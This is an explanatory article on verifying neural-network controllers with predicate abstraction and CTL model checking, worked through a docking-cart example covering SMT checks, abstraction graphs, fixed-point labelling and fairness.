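# Predicate abstraction and CTL model checking for controllers with learned components

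## A controller built from a neural network and rules

Predicate abstraction and CTL model checking are techniques of formal verification, which aims to prove that a program or machine behaves as required. Model checking automatically searches a finite model of a system to determine whether a requirement about the system's behaviour over time holds. CTL (computation tree logic) is a language for writing such requirements. Predicate abstraction produces the finite model from a system with too many states to search, often infinitely many, by grouping the states according to which chosen facts are true in them. Researchers developed both techniques for hardware and hand-written programs, and some now apply them to controllers that contain a neural network.

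A controller reads measurements of some process and picks the next action, such as how hard to brake or which way to turn. Engineers can train part of a controller, usually as a neural network that maps readings to actions, and write other parts as explicit rules. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which a high-performance learned controller runs under a monitor, and a simpler controller with a safety proof takes over when the monitor detects unsafe behaviour. Any controller that combines a learned component with hand-written rules is a *hybrid controller*.

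The word "hybrid" has an older use in the same field, where a *hybrid system* combines continuous change with discrete modes. In a heated room, for instance, the temperature changes continuously while the heater is either on or off, and a different equation governs the temperature in each mode. Such a system may have no learned components, and a hybrid controller may act on a world that changes only in discrete steps.

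### The docking cart

A cart has to dock near a wall without hitting it. Its distance from the wall is x, and it starts anywhere above 3 and up to 10. At each step the controller reads x. While x is above 3, a very small neural network sets the length of the next move:

u = ReLU(0.5x − 1), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

The cart's new distance is then x − u. Once x ≤ 3, a rule overrides the network and the cart stays where it is. "Docked" means 1 ≤ x ≤ 3, and "collision" means x < 1.

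From x = 10 the network's output is 0.5 · 10 − 1 = 4, so the cart moves to 6. From 6 the output is 2 and the cart moves to 4. From 4 the output is 1 and the cart moves to 3, where the rule stops it and the run ends with the cart docked. Without the rule, the network's next outputs would have been 0.5 and 0.25, and the cart would have kept moving towards 2 without ever reaching it.

Algebra covers the other starting points. Above 3, the quantity 0.5x − 1 is positive, so ReLU leaves it unchanged and the new distance is x − (0.5x − 1) = 0.5x + 1. Each such move therefore halves the cart's distance from the point 2. This distance is at most 8 at the start and at most 1 after three moves, so every run docks within three moves. No run collides, because a move from above 3 always ends above 2.5. The example is useful because we know the correct verdicts before running any tool, so a different verdict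 means the tool has lost information somewhere.

In a variant of the example, any move may slip and leave x unchanged. From 10, the cart may now go to 6 or stay at 10. Slipping cannot cause a collision, since a cart that stays above 3 is not near the wall. But the variant permits the endless run 10, 10, 10, …, in which the cart never docks.

Cart and controller form a *closed loop*, in which the network's output changes the distance and the new distance is the network's next input. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) points out that much of the work on verifying neural networks instead concerns single calls of a network, as in image classification. A typical single-call property of the cart's network is that u never exceeds 4 on the starting range. This property holds, but it does not rule out a collision, because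 a cart at distance 3.5 that moved by 4 would hit the wall. Safety depends on how u varies with x and on where each move leaves the cart.

### Why the network is piecewise linear

The cart's network has a single unit, but larger networks repeat the same construction. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, starts with another one-unit example, max(0, 2x + 1), and splits it into two operations. The first is an affine operation, which multiplies the input by a constant and adds another constant. The second is an activation function, here ReLU. In a layered network, each layer applies both operations to a list of numbers. If v is the list of values from the previous layer, the next list is ReLU(Wv + b), where training sets the matrix W and the vector b. ReLU acts on each entry separately.

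A ReLU unit is active when its input is positive, and passes that input on unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. Once it is fixed which units are active, only affine operations remain in the network. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) accordingly defines a network as piecewise linear if its input domain splits into polyhedra (regions with flat sides) and the network computes a linear function on each. The cart's network has two pieces, which meet at x = 2. Its output is 0 below that point and 0.5x − 1 above it. Because the rule takes over at x = 3, the cart never uses the piece where the output is 0.

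A network with n ReLU units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units, though many may be impossible or make no difference. For example, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives a network with two ReLU units whose bends cancel out, so its output equals its input everywhere. Each combination corresponds to a linear piece of the network's function, so proofs can use exact and fast procedures for linear arithmetic. A network of sigmoid units, which follow a smooth curve, has no such pieces.

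### Testing, and the origin of model checking

Even if the cart docks in every test from 10, 9, 8 and so on, the tests don't show that it docks from the points in between. For a network with two pieces it does, but showing this requires the formula. In a network with hundreds of units, a narrow piece may lie entirely between two test points and send the cart into the wall.

Exhaustive testing can be infeasible even when the number of inputs is finite. *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) considers a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. A feasible test therefore covers almost none of them and may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...". Testing does amount to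 a proof when there are few enough inputs to try every one, but this is not the case for controllers that read real-valued measurements. Dijkstra proposed reasoning from the mechanism's internal structure instead of treating it as a black box. For a neural network, that structure is its weights and ReLU units.

At first, reasoning from structure meant writing proofs by hand. In *Model Checking*, the Turing lecture by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), Emerson recalls that the proofs of the 1960s and 1970s worked for small programs but that the approach did not scale, and that a short program might need a long proof. In 1981, he and Edmund Clarke, working in the United States, argued that nobody needs to construct a proof for a concurrent system with finitely many states, because a machine can determine whether the system meets its specification. Clarke quotes the passage in *The Birth of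 Model Checking*. Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis independently discovered essentially the same method in France, which Clarke and Lerda date to 1982 in their own *Model Checking*. According to Emerson, the first reactions were mostly confusion and lack of interest, and many people doubted that the method could work in practice. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis received the Turing Award for 2007.

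### What a model checker takes in and returns

A model checker needs a description of the system and a formula. The description is a *transition system*, which has three parts: a set of states, a relation that specifies which states can follow each state, and a labelling that lists the atomic propositions true in each state. An atomic proposition is a basic statement such as "docked". Clarke and colleagues also require the relation to be total, meaning that every state has at least one successor, so no run ends.

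For the cart, a state is a value of x. Each x above 3 has the single successor 0.5x + 1. Each x of 3 or less is its own successor, so a cart at rest appears as a loop, and every state has a successor, as totality requires. The states from 1 to 3 are labeled "docked", those below 1 are labeled "collision", and those above 3 have neither label. In the slip variant, every x above 3 also has itself as a second successor. The transition system records that a slip can happen but not how likely it is, so a slip that happens once in a million moves is represented the same way as one that happens every other move.

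Given a finite transition system, a state and a formula, the checker determines whether the formula is true at that state. It can also compute the set of all states where the formula is true. If a requirement on all runs fails, most checkers also return a counterexample, a run that violates it. For example, the run that stays at 10 in the slip variant is a counterexample to the requirement that every run eventually docks. EMC, the earliest checker of Clarke and Emerson's school, did not produce counterexamples, and Michael Browne added them to a successor in 1984. Clarke thought it impossible to overestimate their importance for debugging, and some people use model checkers only to find them.

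The time needed to check a CTL formula grows in proportion to the size of the transition system multiplied by the length of the formula, but transition systems are large. A counter with n bits has 2ⁿ states, and n processes with m states each can have mⁿ states between them. This is the *state explosion problem*, which Clarke describes as the major problem in model checking. According to the Turing lecture, listing states one by one may be adequate for up to about a million states, and more compact representations can handle far more. These methods don't directly help with the cart, which has a state for every real number between 3 and 10, so predicate abstraction must first sort its states into finitely many groups.

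### What an SMT solver does

Grouping states requires many checks of whether any state in one group can reach another group in one move. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver can perform these checks. It determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. If there is one, the solver returns "satisfiable" along with values for the variables. A result of "unsatisfiable" from a finished search proves that no values satisfy the constraints.

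To find out whether a cart on the starting range can collide in one move, one asks for a violation:

3 < x ≤ 10, u = ReLU(0.5x − 1), x′ = x − u, x′ < 1.

ReLU splits the problem into two cases. If the unit is inactive, then 0.5x − 1 ≤ 0 and so x ≤ 2, which contradicts x > 3. If it is active, x′ = 0.5x + 1, and x′ < 1 would require x < 0, another contradiction. Both cases fail, the constraints are unsatisfiable, and no first move collides. Replace the last constraint by x′ ≤ 3 and a solution does exist, for instance x = 4 with x′ = 3. Because the constraints describe the violation, "unsatisfiable" is the good news. (Mazouni and colleagues use the labels the other way round, with SAT for a controller that passes.)

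Solvers combine a search over truth values with a procedure for arithmetic. An introductory article, *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, illustrates this with a formula that requires a < 3 and also requires a ≥ 3 or a ≥ 5. The solver first replaces each inequality with a true-or-false variable and looks for a consistent choice of truth values. It finds one in which a ≥ 3 is false and a ≥ 5 is true. The arithmetic procedure rejects this choice because no number is both below 3 and at least 5. The solver adds that fact to the formula as a new constraint and searches again. No consistent choice remains, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

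Katz and colleagues note that directly encoding n ReLU units can force a solver through 2ⁿ subproblems, and that this happens in practice as well as in theory. Their Reluplex algorithm lets a unit's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU function, repairs them as the search goes on, and splits into cases only when it has to. In 2017 they used it to prove properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each. Verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so the worst case remains exponential as far as anyone knows.

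### Sound and complete

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, call a verification algorithm *sound* if it produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, and *complete* if for any neural network it produces one or the other in finite time. Completeness excludes procedures that always give up, which are sound but useless.

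Interval arithmetic carries lower and upper bounds through a calculation one operation at a time. Its proofs are valid, but the method is not complete. If x is between 3 and 10, then 0.5x − 1 is between 0.5 and 4, and so is u. The bounds on x − u are therefore 3 − 4 = −1 and 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. The true lower limit is 2.5, but the calculation gives −1 because it pairs the smallest x with the largest u, which never occur together. A lower bound of −1 does not settle whether a collision can occur.

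Boetius and colleagues describe a complete procedure that resolves this by halving the input range whenever the bounds are inconclusive and trying again on each half. For x between 6.5 and 10, the new distance is at least 2.5, which is safe. For x between 3 and 6.5, the lower bound is 0.75, below the required 1. Splitting this half again at 4.75 gives lower bounds of 1.625 and 2.5, which completes the proof that no first move causes a collision.

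In work on abstraction, "sound" often has a weaker meaning, which is that anything proved about the simplified model is true of the real system, but a violation in the simplified model may be impossible in the real one. If the lower bound of −1 were read as a warning that the cart might end up inside the wall, it would be a false alarm of this kind.

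## Predicate abstraction: grouping states by which facts hold

Predicate abstraction turns the docking cart's infinitely many states into a small graph by recording only the answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions about each state. *Construction of Abstract State Graphs with PVS* (Graf and Saïdi, 1997) introduced the method for programs and protocols with unbounded data. Earlier methods required users to write an abstract version of every operation, prove each one correct, and redo some of that work whenever the system changed. With Graf and Saïdi's method, the user supplies only the questions, and the theorem prover PVS automatically produces the proofs needed to build the graph.

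### Abstract states

A predicate is a constraint on the state variables, such as x = 7 or x ≤ y. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, by Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, defines the method as follows. Let P be a finite set of predicates. An *abstract state* A assigns true or false to every predicate in P. Its *concretization*, written [A], is the set of all concrete states in which the predicates have those truth values. Every concrete state gives each predicate exactly one truth value, so these sets never overlap, and together they cover the whole state space.

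For the cart, take P = {x ≤ 3, x < 1}. Two predicates have four combinations of truth values:

| x ≤ 3 | x < 1 | Concretization | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | x > 3 | far |
| true | false | 1 ≤ x ≤ 3 | docked |
| true | true | x < 1 | collision |
| false | true | empty | none |

The last combination is empty because no number is above 3 and below 1. Graf and Saïdi remove such cases with a *dependency predicate*, a formula that describes how the predicates constrain each other. Here the formula is "if x < 1, then x ≤ 3", which leaves three abstract states.

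Variables with only a few values don't need predicates. In *Abstract and Model Check while you Prove*, Saïdi and Shankar (1999) consider two processes that use a semaphore, a shared counter, to take turns in a critical section. Each process is idle, waiting or in the critical section, but the counter can be any integer. Saïdi and Shankar keep these three values for each process and replace the counter with the predicates sem ≤ 0 and sem > 0, which gives at most 3 · 3 · 2 = 18 abstract states. Similarly, in a controller with a few discrete modes, only the measurements need predicates.

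### Testing a single step

The graph has a step from A to B if at least one concrete state in [A] has a successor in [B]. Every step of the real system therefore has a counterpart in the graph, so the graph is an over-approximation that contains every behaviour of the system and possibly more.

An SMT solver can test for a step. Vinzent and colleagues give an example with two integer variables, x and y, each between 0 and 5, and the single predicate x ≥ y. The predicate is true in 21 of the 36 concrete states and false in the other 15. One operation has the *guard* x ≥ y, a condition that must hold before the operation can run, and the *update* x := x − 1, which lowers x by 1 and leaves y alone. Can this operation lead from the abstract state where the predicate is true to the one where it is false? With x′ and y′ for the values after the step, the solver looks for a solution of

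x ≥ y, x′ = x − 1, y′ = y, x′ < y′, with all four values between 0 and 5.

The constraint x ≥ y appears only once because it describes both the starting group and the guard. One solution is x = y = 1, which gives x′ = 0 and y′ = 1, so the step exists. Only five of the 21 states make this move, those where x and y are equal and at least 1, since at x = y = 0 the update would take x out of its range. Replacing x′ < y′ with x′ ≥ y′ gives a solution too, such as x = 3 and y = 1, so the operation can also leave the predicate true. The operation can't start from a state where the predicate is false, because the guard fails there.

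In *Predicate Abstraction with Minimum Predicates*, Chaki, Clarke and colleagues add a step unless the solver proves it impossible, so they also add it when the solver returns no answer. This may cause a false alarm, but leaving out a real step could hide a collision.

### The cart's graph

When a neural network picks the action, the constraints must describe the network too, which can make each test require far more computation. The cart's network is small enough to replace with algebra. From any x above 3, the next distance is x′ = 0.5x + 1.

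From far, the cart can stay in far, because x = 10 leads to 6, or move to docked, because x = 4 leads to 3. It cannot move to collision, because every move from far ends above 2.5. From docked, the only step leads back to docked, because the rule keeps the cart where it is. Collision also has a step back to itself, because a cart at rest stays at rest, but no other state leads there. A search of the graph from far therefore never reaches collision, which proves that the cart cannot hit the wall.

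The same graph contains the endless run far, far, far, …, although every real run docks within three moves. Each far-to-far step is possible from some concrete state, but no single run contains them all. The cart would have to start above 10 to be far at four consecutive moments. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) explains that such loops arise because the abstraction has no memory and does not distinguish states that are about to leave a group from states that will stay for another step.

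The loss is easiest to see in the slip variant. Slipping adds a step from each far state to itself, but the graph already has a step from far to far, so both carts have the same graph. Any formula checked on it therefore gets the same verdict for both, even though the original cart always docks and the slipping cart may never dock. Telling them apart requires a different choice of predicates.

### Labelling the abstract states

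A CTL formula refers to atomic propositions, so checking it requires the truth value of each one in every abstract state. This is simple if a proposition is a predicate in P, or a combination of such predicates using "and", "or" and "not", because it then has the same truth value in every state of a group. "Docked" and "collision" are such propositions in the cart's graph.

Suppose P contained only x ≤ 3. The docked and collision states would then form a single group, "near", where neither "docked" nor "collision" would have a definite truth value. If we labeled near as collision-free, a checker would pass every controller, including one that drove the cart into the wall. If we labeled it as a collision, the checker would report a crash that the real cart cannot have.

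Vinzent and colleagues count an abstract state as satisfying a constraint if at least one of its concrete states does, so near satisfies both "docked" and "collision". The rule is safe for showing that no unsafe state is reachable, because it can cause false alarms but never hides a reachable unsafe state. It would be wrong for showing that the cart docks, since a run that ended in near would count as a success even if the cart had crashed.

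Peper and colleagues use two labels for each proposition. A proposition *may* hold in an abstract state if it is true in at least one of its concrete states, and it *must* hold if it is true in all of them. To check a requirement, they first rewrite it so that "not" applies only to atomic propositions. They then replace each p with "p must hold" and each "not p" with "it is not the case that p may hold". Their formulas are in linear temporal logic, a relative of CTL, but the labels depend only on how the states are grouped. In the abstract state near, both "docked" and "collision" may hold and neither must. A checker can therefore prove neither that the cart docks nor that it avoids the wall, which is right because the graph lacks the information to decide. Adding x < 1 to P fixes the labels.

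### The cost of adding predicates

Each new predicate can split every group in two, so a set P of predicates allows up to 2^|P| abstract states, where |P| is the number of predicates. Ten predicates allow up to 1,024 states, and twenty allow up to about a million. Chaki and colleagues note that building the abstraction takes exponential time and memory in the worst case, so they search for the smallest set of predicates that suffices.

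The worst case need not occur, because a search from the starting states builds only the abstract states it reaches. Graf and Saïdi tested their method on a protocol from Philips that sends packets over an unreliable channel and gives up after a limited number of retries. Their 19 predicates allow 524,288 combinations of truth values, before counting the positions of the sender and receiver in their programs. The resulting abstract graph had 475 states and 685 steps, and took five hours to build on a workstation of the time. Two years later, Saïdi and Shankar verified the protocol with five predicates and built the abstraction in about 100 seconds. They had also changed the algorithm, so the smaller set of predicates may not account for all of the speedup. An earlier proof of the protocol had required 57 invariants, facts that hold in every reachable state, to justify an abstraction derived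 by hand.

Graf and Saïdi also saved work by computing successors one predicate at a time, which is less precise than testing each pair of abstract states. For a given abstract state and operation, they check whether each predicate is always true or always false after the step. If the prover confirms neither, they allow both values. When the cart is in far, x < 1 is false after every move and x ≤ 3 may be true or false, so the successors are far and docked, as before.

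But this procedure can lose connections between predicates. Suppose an operation sets both x and y to x − 1, and the predicates x ≤ 3 and y ≤ 3 are both false beforehand. After the operation x equals y, so the predicates are either both true or both false. But the procedure checks each predicate separately and finds that each can take either value, so it allows all four combinations, two of which are impossible.

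Ball, Podelski and Rajamani, in *Boolean and Cartesian Abstraction for Model Checking C Programs*, call this loss of connections a Cartesian approximation. In their comparison, the predicate-by-predicate procedure needs a number of theorem prover calls proportional to |P| for each abstract state, whereas the exact abstraction needs exponentially many.

Saïdi and Shankar recover the exact result by finding the strongest formula over the predicates that is true after every step. With k predicates, there are 2^(2^k) formulas that differ in meaning, which is too many to test. But every formula is equivalent to a set of "or" clauses joined by "and", so it is enough to test the clauses. A clause can include each predicate, include its negation, or omit both, which gives 3^k − 1 nonempty clauses. For five predicates, that is at most 242 tests instead of more than four billion. In the example with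 x and y, the clauses "x > 3 or y ≤ 3" and "x ≤ 3 or y > 3" both pass, and together they rule out the two impossible combinations.

### Where the predicates come from

In the 1997 method, the user chooses the predicates, although the tool proposes the conditions in the guards and in the property. Graf and Saïdi consider the guards essential. If a guard is true in only some of a group's states, the graph cannot show whether the operation is available in that group. They also split compound conditions into their parts, because a single predicate for "a or b" does not record which of the two is true.

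The cart's predicates fit this recipe, since x ≤ 3 is the condition that triggers the rule and x < 1 comes from the requirement not to collide. Hand-written rules are good sources of predicates because their conditions are explicit. A trained network is less helpful. Its ReLU units have thresholds, but the only one in the cart's network, at x = 2, is irrelevant to both docking and collision. Vinzent and colleagues supplied their predicates by hand, while other methods derive new ones automatically from false alarms.

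A well-chosen set of predicates can be very small. Ball and colleagues check a C program with four integer variables using only the predicates z = 0 and x = y. In each pass through a loop, the program sets z to 0 and x to the value of y. Then, if w is nonzero, it adds 1 to x and sets z to 1. The loop ends when x = y, and an error follows if z is not 0. The abstraction omits w, so in any pass the addition may or may not happen. The addition makes x = y false, and the loop continues. The loop can end only after a pass without the addition, when z = 0, so the error is unreachable whatever the value of w.

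### Grids

Another way to get finitely many states is to divide the state space into equal boxes. In the August 2026 guide by Peper and colleagues, the user chooses a number of intervals for each variable, and each box of the resulting grid becomes an abstract state. A grid is a predicate abstraction whose predicates compare single variables with the positions of the grid lines. In practice, though, the lines are evenly spaced regardless of where the guards and requirements lie.

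For the cart, we can divide the distances from 0 to 10 into five cells of width 2, assigning each boundary point to the cell above it (10 goes in the top cell). An exact calculation shows that the cell from 8 to 10 leads to the two cells between 4 and 8, the cell from 6 to 8 leads to the one from 4 to 6, and the cell from 4 to 6 leads to the one from 2 to 4, which leads only to itself. This graph proves that the cart comes closer than 4 within three moves, which the graph of far, docked and collision cannot prove. But it does not prove that the cart docks, because the cell from 2 to 4 contains undocked distances such as 3.5, so a boundary at 3 would be more useful than the one at 4.

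A grid with a hundred intervals per variable has 10,000 cells for two variables and a trillion for six. The size of a predicate abstraction depends instead on the number of predicates, and one predicate can relate several variables. The predicate x ≤ y divides the plane along a diagonal, which a grid can only approximate with small steps along the edges of its cells.

Peper and colleagues also compute steps differently. Their simplest method draws a box around all the points that a cell's states can move to, and adds a step to every cell that the box touches. If the true set of points is slanted or curved, the box also touches cells that no state reaches. On the "mountain car" benchmark, in which a small trained network must drive a car up a steep hill, the method verified 84% of the cells that a denser analysis found to meet the requirement. For a unicycle that must reach a goal and avoid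 an obstacle, with 216,000 cells, it verified 22%. Using tighter shapes than boxes barely changed that share but increased the time to build the unicycle's abstraction from 9 to 162 seconds. Sampling the dynamics raised the share to 27%, but samples can miss real steps, so this variant gives only a statistical guarantee.

### Merging neurons

The phrase "neural network abstraction" often refers to shrinking the network rather than the state space. *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, 2020) merges several neurons of a layer into one and replaces the weights on its connections with intervals. Each outgoing interval is the range of the original weights multiplied by the number of merged neurons. Without this multiplication, the method would be unsound. For example, if two neurons each output 1 and the next layer adds their outputs to get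 2, a single merged neuron with the same weights would contribute only 1. The paper proves that the smaller network's possible outputs include every output of the original.

*DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) chooses which neurons to merge by running the network on sample inputs and grouping neurons with similar outputs. One neuron represents each group and takes over the outgoing weights of the others. Merging changes the network's results slightly, and the paper bounds the error for the sample inputs and for small changes to them. It also explains that predicate abstraction does not carry over directly to neurons, because a program state consists of values of variables that predicates can describe, while a neuron is not a state of the system and has no such internal structure.

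Merging neurons in the cart's controller would produce another function from distances to moves. The cart would still have infinitely many states, so a CTL model checker could not use the result by itself. But the two kinds of abstraction can work together. If a smaller network's outputs include all those of the original, it can replace the original in the test for an abstract step. Each test then involves fewer neurons, though the graph may gain steps that the real controller never takes.

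## Writing safety, reachability and liveness in computation tree logic

"The cart must dock" can mean that docking is possible, that it is certain, or that it stays possible whatever has happened so far. All three are true of the original cart. The slipping cart can always still dock, but it might never do so. CTL has a different formula for each meaning, so an engineer has to decide which meaning is intended.

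### Paths, operators and quantifiers

The possible futures of a state form a tree, with the state as the root and its successors as the first branches. The tree continues without end because every state has a successor. *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, 1986) defines a *path* as an infinite sequence of states in which each state can follow the one before it.

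CTL builds formulas from atomic propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→). It also has four temporal operators, each of which describes a single path:

- X p (next): p is true in the next state.
- F p (finally): p is true in at least one state on the path.
- G p (globally): p is true in every state on the path.
- p U q (until): q is true in some state on the path, and p is true in every state before it.

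A *path quantifier* before a temporal operator specifies whether all paths from the current state must fit the operator's description (A) or at least one must (E). In CTL, quantifiers and temporal operators must come in pairs, with the quantifier directly before the operator. For example, AXAX p and AXEX p are CTL formulas, but AXX p and AEX p are not (Finkbeiner, *Verification*). A formula such as EF p describes a state, so it can appear inside another pair.

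Clarke, Emerson and Sistla's definition of "until" makes this exact. A[p U q] is true in a state s if every path s₀, s₁, s₂, … with s₀ = s has a position i ≥ 0 such that q is true in sᵢ and p is true in sⱼ for every j from 0 up to i − 1. For E[p U q], one such path is enough. The other pairs are abbreviations:

AF p = A[true U p], EF p = E[true U p], AG p = ¬EF ¬p, EG p = ¬AF ¬p.

Since i can be 0, the present counts as part of the future. A cart at 3 satisfies AF docked without doing anything.

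A system satisfies a formula if all of its initial states do. Katoen (2012) warns in *CTL Model Checking* that a system with several initial states can therefore fail both a formula and its negation. The cart has many possible starting points. EX docked is true at 4, where the next move leads to 3, and false at 10, so the cart satisfies neither EX docked nor ¬EX docked.

### Patterns for a hybrid controller

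Five formulas cover many of the requirements on a controller that combines a network with rules. For the last one, suppose the cart has an alarm that is on whenever x ≤ 4, and let "rule_in_charge" be true when x ≤ 3.

| Formula | In words | Original cart | Slipping cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG ¬collision | no run ever reaches a collision | true | true |
| EF docked | at least one run docks | true | true |
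| AF docked | every run docks | true | false |
| AG EF docked | wherever the cart gets to, it can still dock | true | true |
| AG(alarm → AF rule_in_charge) | after every alarm, the rule eventually takes charge | true | false |

AG ¬collision is a *safety* property. Any violation shows up after finitely many steps, and no later step can undo it. A cart that never moves satisfies the formula, so safety requirements alone do not ensure that a controller is useful.

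EF docked expresses *reachability*. It is a weak requirement, since a controller can satisfy it even if it crashes on every run but one. It is more useful as a check on the model, because if EF docked is false, either the cart cannot dock or the model is missing a step.

AF docked is a *liveness* property, so only an infinite run can refute it, because a cart that has slipped a thousand times may still dock on the next move. In a finite graph, a checker can present such a run as a path that leads into a loop. AF docked permits a cart to pass through the docking zone and then hit the wall. AF AG docked rules this out by requiring every run to reach a state from which the cart stays docked. A[¬collision U docked] requires every run to dock without a collision on the way, but it does not restrict what happens afterwards.

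AG EF docked distinguishes temporary faults from permanent ones. Suppose a wheel may jam permanently when the cart is at 6. EF docked is still true at 10, because the wheel might not jam. AG EF docked is false, because the cart can reach the jammed state and cannot dock from there. Slipping is a temporary fault and does not violate AG EF docked, because the next move can always succeed.

The handover formula, AG(alarm → AF rule_in_charge), applies "if alarm, then AF rule_in_charge" to every reachable state. Clarke, Emerson and Sistla use the same pattern to show that when two processes share a resource, a process trying to enter its critical region eventually gets in. The pattern sets no deadline, so a rule that takes charge a thousand steps after the alarm satisfies it. AG(alarm → AX rule_in_charge) requires the handover at the very next step, and other formulas can set longer limits. None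 of these formulas prevents the network from regaining control one step after the handover.

### Computing where a formula is true

The labelling algorithm finds all states where a formula is true by working from its smallest parts outwards. For AG EF docked, it finds the states where "docked" is true, then those where EF docked is true, then those where the whole formula is true. After the first stage, it treats the part it has just labelled as an atomic proposition.

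EX and AX need only a look at each state's successors. The other operators concern entire paths, and the algorithm reduces them to single steps with the following laws:

EF p = p ∨ EX EF p
AF p = p ∨ AX AF p
EG p = p ∧ EX EG p
AG p = p ∧ AX AG p

The law for EF says that a state can reach p if p is true there or if some successor can reach p. EF p appears on both sides of the law, so we can treat the law as an equation whose unknown is a set of states. A solution is a *fixed point*, a set that is unchanged when we substitute it into the right-hand side.

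Jackson (2023), in *CTL Model Checking*, solves these equations by repetition. Let pre∃(Y) be the set of states with at least one successor in Y, and pre∀(Y) the set of states whose successors are all in Y. For EF docked, the calculation starts with the empty set and repeats

Y := {states where "docked" is true} ∪ pre∃(Y)

until Y stops changing. For AF docked, pre∀ replaces pre∃.

Consider the slipping cart started at 10. It has four possible positions, 10, 6, 4 and 3. Its steps are 10 → 6, 6 → 4 and 4 → 3, along with a step from each position to itself. The rounds go as follows:

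| Round | EF docked | AF docked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {3} | {3} |
| 2 | {3, 4} | {3}, no change |
| 3 | {3, 4, 6} | |
| 4 | {3, 4, 6, 10} | |
| 5 | no change | |

For EF docked, the second round adds position 4 because it has a step to 3, and then 6 and 10 follow. For AF docked, the second round cannot add 4 because one of its successors is 4 itself, which is not yet in the set, and the calculation stops at {3}. Without slips, the only successor of 4 is 3, so the calculation adds 4, then 6 and 10, and AF docked is true at all four positions.

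The starting point matters because an equation can have several solutions. For the slipping cart, the equation for AF docked has four: {3}, {3, 4}, {3, 4, 6} and the set of all four positions. The set of all four satisfies the equation because it contains every successor of every position. Yet a cart that slips forever never docks, so this solution is wrong. Starting from the empty set gives the smallest solution, the *least fixed point*, in which every state is added within finitely many rounds.

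EG and AG require the largest solution, the *greatest fixed point*, so the calculation starts with all states and removes those that fail. For EG ¬docked, it removes 3 and then stops, because 10, 6 and 4 each have a transition to themselves and so have a successor in the set. The remaining positions are exactly those where AF docked is false, which follows from the definition EG p = ¬AF ¬p.

Jackson justifies the method with a special case of the Knaster–Tarski theorem. Both pre∃ and pre∀ are monotone, meaning that adding states to Y never removes states from the result. In a model with n states, the calculation therefore reaches the least or greatest fixed point within n rounds.

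Golia works through the handover pattern, AG(p → AF q), on a four-state model. We can read p as "alarm" and q as "rule_in_charge". The alarm is on in states 1 and 3, and the rule is in charge only in state 2. To find violations, the algorithm rewrites the formula as ¬EF(p ∧ EG ¬q). States 3 and 4 each have a path on which q never holds, and of these two, only state 3 has the alarm on. Every state can reach state 3, so the formula is false in all four, including state 2, where the rule is already in charge.

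### What the labelling costs

Going over the whole graph in every round can take time proportional to the square of the model's size. Faster versions avoid this repeated work. Katoen's procedure for EF queues each state once, when it joins the set, and then checks only that state's predecessors. The procedure for EG counts how many of each state's successors are still in the set and removes the state when the count reaches zero. When computing EG ¬docked for the slipping cart, position 4 starts with a count of 2. Removing position 3 lowers the count to 1, where it stays because position 4 is its own successor.

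Clarke, Emerson and Sistla prove that the complete algorithm runs in time

O(length of formula × (number of states + number of transitions)).

The length counts every operator and every proposition. If AG and EF each count as one operator, AG EF docked has length 3. The slipping cart's graph has 4 states and 7 transitions, so the product is 3 · (4 + 7) = 33, and the running time is at most a constant multiple of that.

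Formulas for controllers are usually short, so state explosion remains the main difficulty. In *Towards realistic large random models of labeled transition systems*, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2026) examines 281 models with between 2 and 10²⁵⁴ states from the Model Checking Contest, an annual competition between tools.

### Ruling out endless bad luck

The slipping cart fails AF docked because in some runs it slips on every move from some point on. If each move slips independently with the same probability below 1, such runs have probability zero. The checker still considers them because the transition system has no probabilities.

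A *fairness assumption* excludes these runs. CTL has no formula for "docked eventually holds on every fair path", so Clarke, Emerson and Sistla redefine the path quantifiers. The user supplies one or more sets of states, and a path is *fair* if it visits each set infinitely often. The quantifier A then means "on all fair paths", and E means "on at least one fair path".

For the cart, we should assume that slips never go on forever. We can't express this directly as a fairness set, because a slip is a step and fairness sets contain states. Clarke, Emerson and Sistla have the same problem with concurrent processes and solve it by copying each state to record which process acted last. We can likewise split each of the positions 10, 6 and 4 into two copies, one for a cart that has just slipped and one for a cart that has not. The fairness set contains every state in which the cart has not just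 slipped, including 3, where it is at rest. Each series of slips on a fair path must then end with a successful move, and the cart docks after at most three successful moves, so AF docked is now true from every position.

A checker can confirm this by looking for a fair path on which the cart never docks. It deletes the docked states and divides the rest of the graph into *strongly connected components*, groups in which every state can reach every other. A fair path that avoids docking exists only if some component contains a cycle and at least one state from each fairness set. In the cart's graph, the only cycles left are self-loops on the "just slipped" copies of 10, 6 and 4. None of these states is in the fairness set, so no such path exists. The method multiplies the checking time by the number of fairness sets.

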